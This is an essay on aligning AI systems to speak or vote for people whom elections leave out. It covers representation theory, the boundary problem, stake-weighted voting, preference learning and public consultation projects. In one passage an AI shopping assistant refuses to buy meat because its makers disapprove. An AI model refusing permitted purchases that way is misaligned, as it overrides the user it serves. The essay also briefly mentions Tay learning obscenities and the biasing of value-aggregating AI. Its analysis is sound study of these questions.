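# Aligning an AI to represent people whom existing institutions leave out

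## Who is left out, and what it means to represent them

An AI representative is an AI system that states positions, votes or bargains on behalf of people other than its owner or maker. People are left out when an institution does not register their views or interests. Most proposals for AI representatives start with the people left out by elections: those who do not vote, those who vote but keep losing, those who have no vote, and those not yet born. Because these people did not choose the system that speaks for them, its builder has to decide whom it speaks for, what entitles it to do so, and what it should do when they have told it nothing. A human politician can mostly leave such questions to the election.

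The artists' collective Computer Lars launched the Synthetic Party in Denmark in 2022. According to The Local's *Could next party in Danish parliament be led by AI?* (2022), the collective wanted to reach the roughly 15 percent of Danes who had not voted in 2019, and believed they had stayed away because no traditional party appealed to them. Its AI system analysed everything that Denmark's fringe parties had published since 1970 and produced a programme, which included a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than double the average salary. The party needed 20,182 signatures to stand for parliament and had four. The project was partly a joke, but the founder, Asker Bryld Staunæs, was serious about the link between non-voters and microparties, and made it central to a later talk on "algorithmic representation" that Aarhus University announced. The link is shaky because Computer Lars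 used the writings of people who write manifestos for tiny parties, who are among the most politically active, as a guide to what inactive people want.

Young members of the Senú, an Indigenous community, developed Gaitana IA, which appeared on Colombian ballots in March 2026. It is a platform on which citizens propose and debate measures, and a proposal needs the approval of at least 100 people. Two human candidates ran on its behalf and would have held the seats. According to Latin America Reports' *‘Gaitana IA’* (2026), it won under 3,000 votes, less than 2 percent of those cast for the Indigenous seat. Unknown candidates often do badly, so the count is weak evidence about what voters think of AI. Still, the election let voters reject Gaitana IA, a check that is missing when a system speaks for people who never vote.

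### Four kinds of left-out people

Abstainers are people who have the right to vote in an election but do not use it. In the US midterms of November 2026, 49 percent of eligible Americans voted, according to preliminary figures in Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026). That was the second-highest midterm turnout in more than a century. The League of Women Voters (2026) put the number of ballots at about 124.3 million. These figures imply that some 130 million people abstained, more than voted. Election officials count abstainers and publish the total, but do not use it to allot seats. *Proportional Non-Voter Sortition* (2024), an article in democratic theory, proposes filling some seats by lot from among the non-voters, in proportion to their number. The article does not specify the rate for converting non-voters into seats. With the American figures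 for 2026, a one-to-one rate would give non-voters just over half the chamber, and half that rate would give them about a quarter.

People who don't vote leave themselves out, and their reasons are mostly unknown. In Searcy County, Arkansas, turnout fell from 55.5 percent in 2022 to 38.8 percent in 2026. In The Gilmer Mirror's *Voter turnout surged in many states in the midterms* (2026), Laurie Gross, a former election commissioner in the county, guessed that the reasons might include races that few people cared about, the war in Iran, and bitterness over a state law that limited local control of cryptocurrency mines. Gross added that nobody can know why a person did not vote without asking that person. The reason matters to anyone building an AI to represent nonvoters, because a resident who stayed home in anger about the mines has a grievance that someone could voice, while a resident who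 found the ballot dull may be content with any result.

A persistent minority votes but keeps losing because the same majority outnumbers it on issue after issue. Black voters cast more than a third of Louisiana's early ballots in November 2026, according to *Louisiana Lost a Majority-Black District, but Black Voters Are Still Showing Up* (Mahoney, 2026). Earlier that year, the US Supreme Court had struck down the state's congressional map as an illegal racial gerrymander. A month after the ruling, the state approved a new map with one fewer majority-Black district, according to PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026). Officials still count every Black voter's ballot, but there are now fewer districts where those ballots can add up to a majority.

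Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) treats this as a real inequality, and argues that the majoritarian view of democracy cannot explain it because it overlooks the power that comes from numbers. Each member of the minority has one vote like everyone else, but fewer people on the same side. A minority can become less persistent, though, and one with allies sometimes wins through them. NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026) found that the Democratic wave that November held off a record drop in Black representation in Congress for the time being.

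Some living people cannot vote because of rules that other people made: children, resident non-citizens, some prisoners, and foreigners whom a decision affects. The age limit alone excludes many people. Stetkiewicz and Searles, of the youth-research centre CIRCLE, projected that close to 8.5 million young Americans would come of voting age between the 2024 presidential election and the 2026 midterms. Their exclusion ends when they reach voting age, while a non-citizen's may last a lifetime. Turnout statistics do not count these people as non-voters. The UF Election Lab's *2026 General Election Turnout* (2026) starts from adults living in the United States and subtracts non-citizens and, depending on state law, felons, so the 51 percent who "did not vote" include none of them. Whether all these people ought to have a say is disputed, and an AI's builder cannot settle the question by looking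 at a voter roll.

People not yet born have no vote, and no legislature can give them one. If Americans keep coming of age at about the present rate, several million of those eligible to vote in the 2046 midterms will have been born after the 2026 midterms. That number is uncertain because it depends on what living people decide in the meantime. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) points out that an AI system that follows the preferences of living people will look after future people only as far as the living care about them, and that this care is likely to weaken with distance in time. Gabriel therefore prefers to base concern for future people on their own value.

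The builder's main difficulty differs for each group. Ballots and polls already record much of what a persistent minority wants, but its members lack the influence to get it. Abstainers could gain influence by voting, but what they want is unclear. Adult non-citizens can answer a questionnaire as well as citizens can, but nobody can ask people who will be born in 2060 what they want, so anything a system says on their behalf is someone's theory of what they would say.

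### What it means to represent someone

The plainest definition in Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is that to represent people is to make them present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats the book as the common starting point for the subject. Pitkin examined how people use the word and found that they mean several things by it. One is authorisation, in which people give someone the right to speak for them, as in an election. Another is accountability, the power of the represented to demand reasons from their representative and to sanction or remove that person. Both concern the representative's formal position, and neither provides a standard for how well the representative does the job. A member of parliament whom voters elected and can easily remove may still represent them badly.

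The other senses do provide a standard for judging a representative. A representative who resembles the represented, by sharing their background, interests or experiences, is judged by how accurate the likeness is. One who serves as a symbol, as a monarch does for a country, is judged by whether people accept the symbol. One who acts for people, which Pitkin called substantive representation, is judged by whether the results serve them.

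A language model that answers survey questions exactly as abstainers would resembles them only in the opinions it gives, not in how they live. Abstainers haven't authorised it and can't dismiss it. A developer who claims that the model's accuracy entitles it to cast votes is confusing two senses of representation, resemblance and authorisation, and Pitkin thought that such confusions aggravate many disputes about what representatives should do. Accountability also has two senses. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, distinguishes giving an account of one's actions from being open to punishment for them. Software can produce an account for anyone at any hour, though the account may be false. Sanction is harder to arrange, because the people represented, or someone answerable to them, must be able to switch the system off or change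 it.

People have long disagreed about whose judgement a representative should follow. A delegate does what constituents have said they want, while a trustee does what the trustee thinks best, even against their wishes. Edmund Burke defended the trustee position to the electors of Bristol in 1774, arguing that a representative owes them judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Scholars most often associate the delegate position with James Madison, who warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge. When they are not, responsiveness to many different constituents offers some protection.

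Silent constituents are a problem for both delegates and trustees. They give a delegate no instructions. A trustee can act without instructions, but Burke's voters could remove him, and a trustee without some such check is simply a person, or a machine, with opinions about what is good for other people. Andrew Rehfeld, a later theorist, showed that there are more than two options, because the labels "delegate" and "trustee" each combine answers to three separate questions: whether a representative aims at the good of all or of a part, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how far the representative responds to sanctions. A builder can set these separately. A system could argue only for abstainers and rely on their own survey answers, yet not respond to any sanction from them.

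Pitkin tried to combine both sides of the dispute. The representative must act in the interest of the represented and in a way they do not object to. The represented must count as people capable of judgement, and their wishes, which need not steer each decision, must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". Abstainers meet this condition easily, since they can complain or vote if they dislike what a system says. A small child meets it in part. People not yet born cannot meet it, at least while the decision is open, so anyone who claims to represent them in Pitkin's full sense needs a substitute for their objections.

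### Whose wishes a language model already follows

Most AI representatives would run on a language model, which already reflects some people's wishes before anyone assigns it a constituency. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, explain that developers first train a neural network on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. They then fine-tune it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. Preference learning derives that reward from people's choices. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability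 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores two points higher, raters should choose it about 88 percent of the time. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

That calculation uses only recorded choices, so it leaves out anyone who made no comparisons. A group that made 2 percent of the comparisons supplies 2 percent of the evidence. The developer selects the raters, writes their instructions and decides which prompts they see. The raters are unlikely to include children and cannot include people not yet born. When raters disagree, their choices must still be combined into a single score per answer, and how minorities fare depends on the rule for combining them. Gabriel makes the general point that anyone using human data to train a model still faces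 the questions of whose data to use and whether the choices in it were good. A builder can later instruct or retrain the model to speak for abstainers in Arkansas, but it will do so with habits learned from other people's choices, and the abstainers may not share those habits.

### The decisions in order

Lazar and Manuali reviewed projects in which language models summarise public comments, combine opinions, moderate discussions or stand in for individual voters by predicting their preferences. They concluded that such models should stay out of formal democratic decisions, though they may improve public debate outside them. They argue partly that some democratic activity has value in itself, which automation would lose. This objection is strongest for people who could still take part, such as abstainers, and weaker for infants, who lose no chance to vote when someone else speaks for them.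 They also argue that people with competing interests need a fair and transparent procedure to reconcile them, which a model's prediction cannot replace. That objection applies to every left-out group. A builder should therefore know from the outset whether the system will only contribute a position to a debate or will also cast a vote.

Whichever it is, the same decisions follow, and their order matters. Computer Lars started with an archive of manifestos, so it had a programme before it had any good reason to say whose programme it was.

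1. Constituency: which people the system stands for, and who draws the boundary. "Non-voters" could mean the abstainers of one election or everyone who lacks a ballot.
2. The right to speak: what entitles the system to talk or vote for people who did not appoint it, and whether their acceptance, an official mandate or mere usefulness is enough.
3. Wants or interests: whether the system follows what people say they want, what they would want if they knew more, or what is good for them. This is the choice between delegate and trustee again, with more positions in between.
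4. Inference: how to find out those wants or interests when the people concerned are silent, and how large an error is tolerable.
5. Weighing: how much the result should count against the claims of people who do vote, and against disagreement within the constituency itself.
6. Correction: who can notice that the system has misrepresented its constituency, and who has the power to overrule it, retrain it or shut it down. For the unborn that has to be somebody else, and the builder must then ask by what right that person speaks.

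## Deciding who belongs to the constituency

Holding a vote to decide whom an AI representative should stand for requires choosing the voters, which raises the same question again. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Shapiro and Hacker-Cordón (2009), in *Outer edges and inner edges*, point out that majority rule works only once somebody has settled the question "majority of whom?". Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of a referendum on a treaty in Northern Ireland, which could include Northern Ireland alone, the whole United Kingdom, or the Irish Republic as well. A Unionist and an Irish nationalist may both be committed democrats and still reject each other's choice of voters.

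Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected the problem of deciding who belongs to the constituency. Frederick Whelan, writing in 1983, thought democratic theory could not solve it. If the people affected by a decision should make it, somebody must first decide who those people are. Presumably the people affected by that earlier decision should make it too, and so on without end.

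Arrhenius replies that Whelan has confused an ideal with a procedure. Who is affected by a decision depends on its consequences and on people's interests, which can be investigated without a vote, just as utilitarians don't vote on what well-being is. The question of who is affected can therefore have a right answer without a prior election, but this doesn't settle who may act on that answer when people disagree about it. For an AI representative, the builder will act on it unless someone else steps in.

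### Affected or subjected

Theorists mostly defend one of two principles for drawing the constituency's boundary. Lagerspetz (2015) defines both carefully in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, though mainly to criticise the first. Under the all-affected principle, competent adults have an equal right to take part in a decision if and only if it is likely to affect their interests significantly. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone a government rules should be able to take part in its decisions. Olympe de Gouges used the second idea during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

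Suppose a country plans a dam just above its border. The dam would supply a city with cheap electricity and ruin the fishing in villages on the other side. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who must obey the country's laws. That includes the city's residents, non-citizens among them, and a farmer in a distant province whom the dam will neither help nor harm, but not the villagers. The all-affected principle would include the villagers and exclude the farmer. Arrhenius thinks cases like this count against the all-subjected principle. Danes are not bound by Swedish law on the upkeep of nuclear plants across the water from Copenhagen, but they would like a say in it, and Arrhenius thinks they are right to want one.

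The all-subjected principle can reach across borders too. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin notes that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. If the upstream country made it a crime for anyone anywhere to plot against the dam, the villagers would be subject to that law and should have a say in it, but the principle would still give them no say in whether to build the dam.

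The all-affected principle has a worse problem, which Goodin identified in 2007. If only people whose situation actually changes count as affected, the villagers have a right to vote on the dam only if the voters approve it and the villagers lose their fish. Their right to vote would then depend on the result of the vote. Including everyone whom any of the options could affect avoids this problem, but it brings in more or less everybody, because the money for the dam could also go to schools in the capital or vaccines on another continent. Goodin accepted this and concluded that, ideally, almost everyone on earth would have a vote on almost every decision made anywhere.

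Lagerspetz replies that people turned to the principle for help in drawing boundaries, which an ideal without boundaries doesn't give. Goodin had suggested approximating the ideal as far as is practical. But if the whole world cannot vote on the dam, the next-largest group should not necessarily vote instead, since the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one.

Including too many people can also do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, on which a million unaffected people may also vote. Goodin had argued that the extra votes do no damage because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz doubts this, because people also vote on prejudice and on dislike of how their neighbours live. Goodin's argument is weak even if they do vote at random. The gap between the two sides among a million random voters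 has a standard deviation of a thousand votes, so a thousand affected people who all agreed would still lose about 16 percent of the time. If the million split 51 to 49, their margin of 20,000 votes would decide the outcome however the thousand voted.

Goodin's more recent proposal is more practical. Local voters would decide local matters, and a higher tier of government with limited powers would handle matters that cross borders. Everyone affected by those matters would have a vote. For the dam, this might be a river authority elected by voters in both countries. Somebody would still have to decide which matters cross borders, but that is a narrower question than who should vote on everything.

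These principles concern who may take part, but an AI can also represent people who can't. Lagerspetz leaves children and future generations out of the all-affected principle, and treats speaking for the unborn as an arrangement that may improve decisions rather than as their right. A system that only contributes to a debate can therefore include a wide range of people in its constituency, because hearing the villagers' case takes no votes away from the city. If the system casts votes, its constituency needs much stricter limits.

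### Weighting by stake

Both principles, as stated so far, give the same vote to a villager who would lose a livelihood and a city resident who would save a little on electricity. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose instead that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much the choice affects that person's interests; strong feelings alone do not count. Someone with no stake gets no vote, so the same rule also decides who belongs to the constituency. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they think is the case in national elections.

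If 60 city residents would each gain one unit from the dam and 40 villagers would each lose three, the dam wins by 60 to 40 with equal votes but loses by 120 to 60 when votes are weighted by stake. In general, the weight of person i in a choice between options x and y is |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where I measures how well that person's interests fare under each option. The function f can give extra weight to people who are badly off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that, if everyone votes according to their interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the larger sum of f(I). This also rules out cycles in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

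The choice of f can decide the result even when the votes and the facts stay the same. Suppose the dam would raise each city resident from 100 to 121 on some scale of living standards, and lower each villager from 25 to 9. If f leaves the numbers as they are, the city has 60 × 21 = 1,260 points and the villages have 40 × 16 = 640, so the dam goes ahead. If f is the square root, each city resident has a stake of 1 and each villager a stake of 2, so the dam loses 80 to 60.

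Weighting votes by stakes requires someone to measure the stakes first, and that person has a lot of power. Goodin warns that people asked how much they have at stake would have a reason to exaggerate, so he wants an independent assessment before anyone weights votes this way. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed after such an assessment, because an assessor can know roughly how much a choice matters to people without knowing which option they favour. Goodin would prefer to give everyone one vote for a body that handles many subjects, hoping that people's stakes even out across them. He acknowledges that this may fail for a single-purpose body such as a water board, which is the sort of body that might decide on a dam.

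Weighting also matters when an AI represents people who abstain. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that when a 40 percent minority cares a great deal and a 60 percent majority does not, low turnout in the majority can let the minority win, as weighting would have. If everyone in the minority votes, this happens when just over a third of the majority stays home. An AI representative that cast a full ballot for each absent member of the majority would reverse the result. Its builder may mean to include people who were left out, but end up helping people with little at stake outvote people with a lot.

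### Three questions for the designer

The same problem arises for any AI meant to follow a group's values. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. Planning software that served the dam company perfectly would be directly aligned but could lack social alignment entirely.

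Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the designer's task into three questions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are), and aggregation (how to combine them into one view that the system can act on). If a self-driving car learned how fast to drive from its passengers, only they would have standing, although everyone else has to live with the pollution. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter. Those users, whom Microsoft had not set out to make Tay's constituency, quickly taught it obscenities.

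The way a designer measures people's values can undo a decision to count more people. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. The annual discount rates ran from −6 percent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured the rates. A designer who used living people's views to decide how much the future matters could therefore get almost any answer, depending on the study chosen.

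Baum argues that a designer can't leave the AI to work out who should count, because any process for deciding this must begin with somebody's views. Women in the United States and elsewhere, for example, first won the vote when men voted to give it to them. A narrow electorate can widen itself, but only if its existing members agree. The designer therefore has to choose a starting point, though it doesn't follow that all starting points are equally arbitrary. Baum allows that designers can impose their own views less by consulting society.

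The constituency can also change after the designer has defined it. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of later work by Baum, notes that people who wanted to bias an AI based on society's aggregate values could try to change who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide.

### Whom extrapolated volition includes

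The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for a very wide constituency in 2004. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligent AI would act on what humankind would want if people were wiser, knew more and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Read literally, the proposal includes abstainers, prisoners, foreigners, murderers and children, and Baum notes that about a quarter of all living people are under 15. Gabriel asks whether an AI that learns from human behaviour should leave out sociopaths and fanatics, and Baum adds that a designer who excludes such people must first define them.

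Yudkowsky's starting group excludes animals and people not yet born. The people included might choose to protect both if they were wiser, as a defender can argue, but that protection would depend entirely on their goodwill. Baum gives the example of factory-farm robots that learn their values only from humans. They could continue the present treatment of livestock, or make it worse by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. In 2023 the philosopher Adrià Moret proposed a "sentientist" version of extrapolated volition, which would directly consider the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and possible digital minds.

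Future people could vastly outnumber the living, and anyone can copy an AI as often as they like. If each had an equal vote, either group could outvote everyone alive today. Excluding them for that reason would also be uncomfortable, and Baum compares it to apartheid, under which a white minority denied the vote to a black majority that would have outvoted it. A group may also deserve inclusion but be impossible to represent. Sjöstedt (2023), in *Should Democracy Become Intergenerational?*, finds that the standard principles of inclusion seem to cover future generations, but argues that nobody can democratically represent people born too late ever to approve or reject what a representative did for them.

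### Who has been asked

AI developers who have consulted the public have asked much smaller groups. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, in English, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the group as roughly representative of the United States public. Anthropic merged duplicate principles, edited them slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles in training a model it released. People in other countries who use Anthropic's models had no part in the project.

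PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, recorded how 1,500 people born in 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models. Nearly all the conversations were in English, though, so the dataset provides little evidence about people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese. Google DeepMind's STELA project instead held discussions with groups in the United States that such research had tended to under-represent.

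In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The same year, researchers at Meta and elsewhere published Community Alignment, a set of almost 200,000 comparisons of model answers, made in five languages by people in the United States, Brazil, France, India and Italy. It deals with the language problem better than PRISM does, but it covers only five countries, compared with PRISM's 75.

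None of these projects used either principle to decide whom to include. A sample of American adults doesn't represent everyone Anthropic's models affect, or everyone who must follow the company's rules. Children and future people took no part. Abstainers could have taken part, but a sample that matches the country by age and income can still include too few of them.

Ovadya and colleagues grade such exercises from level 0, where a company decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system also decides when and how to consult people. They place Collective Constitutional AI at about level 1, where the public informs a decision that the company still makes. In their scheme, each consultation starts from a question and a population that somebody has already chosen. Higher levels give the public more power over the answer, but somebody still has to choose the first population.

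### Whether asking the public helps

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) examines the reasons for letting the public, rather than ethics experts, choose an AI's values. One reason is that people know best what is good for them. This is plausible where experts share a bias against some group, but supporters of public input also have to explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

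Another reason to seek public input is the wisdom of crowds. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 people judge independently and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. But the majority will almost always be wrong if each person has only a 45 percent chance. Real people read the same news and influence one another, so their judgements are seldom independent. The theorem would work just as well for a panel of experts. It also assumes that questions of value have correct answers, and many people favour public input because they doubt this.

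Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in an argument about coercion. If an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its makers disapprove, the makers are imposing their values on the user, and giving the user a say might make that legitimate. But the refusal is coercive only if the user has no alternative. Someone who can easily switch to another assistant or buy meat elsewhere is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. Competition between differently aligned systems could therefore reduce the need for public input. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that any consultation needs rules, and that some of those affected could reasonably reject them, a problem close to Whelan's regress. They conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and favour combining the two.

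Users can switch to another system, but left-out people are often not users. The villagers below the dam can't opt out of a system that the upstream government has appointed to speak for them. If it tells the river authority that they would accept compensation, the authority may act on that even if the villagers have never heard of the system. There is therefore a stronger case for asking the villagers than for asking the shopper.

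## By what right an unelected representative speaks

An AI system that the upstream government appoints to speak for the villagers below its dam has no mandate from them. Human spokespeople have often lacked a mandate too. The oldest defence of such spokespeople is virtual representation, the idea that people can represent others who never elected them, provided that both have the same interests.

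### Virtual representation

Defenders of the British government used this argument in 1765, when Parliament was taxing American colonies that elected none of its members. In *The Regulations Lately Made*, Thomas Whately, a Treasury official, accepted that British subjects should pay only taxes their representatives had agreed to, but denied that the colonists had no representatives. Nine tenths of the people in Britain could not vote either. Old Sarum, a borough with hardly any inhabitants, elected members of Parliament, while Birmingham and Manchester elected none. Whately argued that Parliament still represented Manchester, because every member sat for the whole country. He said the same of the colonists and all other British subjects: "none are actually, all are virtually represented in Parliament".

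The Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany, in *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies* (1765), granted that this might be true of Manchester. Its residents could acquire the right to vote, and they had neighbours, friends and relations who already voted. They were also subject to the same taxes as voters and members of Parliament, so Parliament could not oppress them without oppressing voters and its own members too. Americans had no such protection, since a tax on the colonies might fall on no English voter and could even spare English voters a tax of their own.

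James Mill later applied the same reasoning to women. In *Government*, an essay for the Encyclopaedia Britannica in the 1820s, he argued that people whose interests are "indisputably included in those of other individuals" could lose the vote "without inconvenience". He included children, through their parents, and almost all women, through their fathers or husbands (Online Library of Liberty, *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*). But English law at the time gave a husband control of most of his wife's property, so their interests in it were opposed. Mill also based the essay on the premise that people with power over others will abuse it, but gave no reason why husbands should be an exception, as the historian Thomas Macaulay pointed out in 1829.

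Supporters of votes for women went further and denied that shared interests were enough. In *Enfranchisement of Women* (1851), Harriet Taylor Mill, who married James Mill's son, reported the resolutions of an American women's convention that every adult who must obey the law is entitled to a voice in making it, and that every taxpayer is entitled to a "direct share" in government. On this view, even a perfectly devoted husband has no right to vote on his wife's behalf.

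Edmund Burke gave virtual representation its best-known definition in *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792), 27 years after the quarrel over American taxes. He described it as "a communion of interests, and a sympathy in feelings and desires" between people and those who act in their name without being chosen by them, and he used the idea to argue for letting more people vote. He thought virtual representation was often better than elected representation, because people may choose badly but are seldom mistaken about a common interest. But he held that it could not last without some basis in actual representation. A member of Parliament had to have some relation to the people concerned, which usually meant that some of them could vote.

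Irish Catholics had no such relation to their parliament. By Burke's count, six or seven hundred thousand Protestants ruled some two million Catholics as "an adverse description", a group defined by its opposition to them. Candidates had no reason to respect or fear people without votes. Some landlords refused to let land to Catholics because a Protestant tenant brought a vote with him. Burke did not want universal suffrage, but he thought Catholics who met suitable qualifications should have the vote. In 1793 the Irish parliament gave it to those with enough property.

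A language model fails Dulany's test because no law that harms abstainers also harms the model. The company operating it has interests, but they may have little to do with those of abstainers and can conflict with them. A builder could try to tie the operator's interests to those of abstainers, for instance by letting a random panel of abstainers decide each year whether the operator keeps its contract. The operator would then have something to fear from them, as Burke thought a representative should. Without such an arrangement, a claim that the model "shares the concerns" of abstainers describes its output but gives them no protection.

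Dulany's argument also challenges the claim that abstainers need a machine to represent them. Abstainers pay the same taxes as voters and often live with them, so voters may already be their virtual representatives. How well voters represent them depends on how much the two groups want the same things, and only evidence about abstainers can settle that.

### Representation as a claim

Virtual representation assumes that somebody already knows the interests of the represented. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, finds the same assumption in Pitkin, who concentrates on the representative and takes the represented as given. Saward argues that representatives also depict the people they speak for. A candidate who promises to protect "hard-working families" from higher taxes makes one claim about the candidate and another about the families. The families may accept both claims, or reply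 that they would rather have better schools.

A representative claim in this sense has five parts. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, and the object is related to a referent. In one of Saward's examples, the maker tells western politicians (the audience) that the singer Bono (the subject) symbolises the needs of societies deep in debt (the object). The referent is the societies themselves. Their inhabitants are not the audience here and may never learn of the claim.

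The object is a portrait of the referent, and Saward says the two differ as a Rembrandt self-portrait differs from Rembrandt. Such a portrait can fail, as when the Conservative leader Michael Howard depicted the public as deeply worried about immigration at the 2005 British election and the vote did not support this. People can also challenge the maker of a claim by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?", which Saward calls reading back.

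A critical essay also titled *Making representations* argues that Saward does not need the referent. If nobody can reach the referent without interpretation, he need only say that people offer rival portraits and argue about them. The criticism has some force, since a survey of abstainers is also a portrait, made by whoever wrote the questions. But the referent is worth keeping for an AI representative, because the AI's maker can easily refine a portrait for years without meeting anyone the portrait is supposed to depict. Abstainers who answer a survey at least have a chance to contradict the person who wrote it.

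Saward's 2006 article mainly explains how claims to represent people work and leaves open which of them deserve acceptance. He later argued in *Making Representations* that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. For a machine that speaks for abstainers, this would mean at least that the abstainers know about it, understand what it says for them and have an easy way to object. Their silence would not count as acceptance, because people who ignore elections are likely to ignore a chatbot too.

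Andrew Rehfeld's test is much easier to pass. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, under his general theory someone is a representative if a relevant audience accepts them as one, even if that audience doesn't include the people represented. For example, if the United Nations General Assembly seats a dictator's envoy, the envoy represents the country there even if its people object. Likewise, if the river authority's rules let an AI system speak for the villagers, the system is their representative. Rehfeld treats its legitimacy as a separate question. His theory therefore sets almost no requirements for the system itself, and a few officials could create an AI representative for a million people by changing their rules of procedure.

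### Surrogates and self-appointed representatives

Elected politicians also speak for people who cannot vote for them, which Jane Mansbridge calls surrogate representation. The standard example is Barney Frank, a gay congressman from Massachusetts who took up the cause of gay people throughout the United States. A gay man in Texas could not vote Frank in or out, so Mansbridge judges surrogates as a group. She asks whether the legislature as a whole represents interests and perspectives roughly in proportion to the number of people who hold them, especially where they conflict.

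Applied to AI, this standard requires counting a group's existing advocates before adding another. Abstainers who want cheaper rent may already have dozens of advocates in parliament, while those who want a local mine closed have none. A system that argued equally for both would do too much for the first group, which needs it less. Mansbridge also observed that surrogates often feel responsible for people whose experiences they share, and that donors can buy surrogates outside their own districts. A language model has no such experiences. Money matters at least as much for a model as for politicians, because whoever pays for the model will probably choose whom it represents.

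Laura Montanaro studies self-appointed representatives, such as charities and activists. She distinguishes the people a representative's claim affects from those who in practice authorise the representative. A development charity affects poor farmers abroad, but donors at home fund it and can stop giving if they dislike what it says. Montanaro considers such a representative democratic to the extent that the affected people can themselves authorise it and hold it to account. An AI representing abstainers might have investors, subscribers and thousands of enthusiastic users, none of them abstainers. Its popularity would then not show whether abstainers support it.

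Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) is about people who become informal representatives because an audience treats them as such, sometimes against their will. If a resident complains about the dam on television, officials may start to treat her as speaking for the valley. Since her words affect how officials treat her neighbours, Salkin thinks she acquires duties to her neighbours, including to consult them and tolerate their disagreement. She can also try to correct the officials' impression.

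A chatbot could end up in the resident's position without its developer intending it. If a reporter asks it what non-voters think about pensions and prints the answer as the non-voters' opinion, readers may take the chatbot for their spokesperson. Software cannot owe anyone a duty, so the duties would have to fall on the reporter and the developer. The reporter could interview some non-voters. The developer cannot consult every group users might ask about, but can at least train the model to label its answer a guess and describe the evidence behind it.

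### Alcoff's objection and the replies

Even a well-meaning spokesperson can do harm. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects what the words mean and how much listeners believe them. When privileged people speak for less privileged ones, listeners tend to credit the speaker, and the practice reinforces the arrangement that kept the others unheard. Such speakers also define the people they speak for. In a passage Saward quotes, Alcoff wrote that to speak for others is to represent their needs, goals and situation, "and in fact, who they are".

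This objection applies especially to language models. A model can state the villagers' case clearly, in the style officials are used to reading, at any length and at any hour. Officials might well prefer that to hearing from a villager who may arrive late, ramble, and ask for something not on the agenda. Saward warns that claims to represent people can make their absence from politics seem normal, and an official who already has the model's account of the villagers' view on file has less reason to visit the valley.

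Alcoff accepted that people may sometimes speak for others. Keeping quiet about an injustice because it happens to someone else is also a political choice, and it may harm the victims. Alcoff asks would-be spokespeople to examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, take responsibility for it, and look at its effects. A developer can do all of this, though examining its motives will often be uncomfortable if they are commercial.

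Saward replies that a claim can also give people something to fight. Residents who had never thought of themselves as "non-voters" may start to organise when an AI misrepresents them under that name. This is plausible for adults who hear about the claim, but it doesn't apply to infants or people not yet born.

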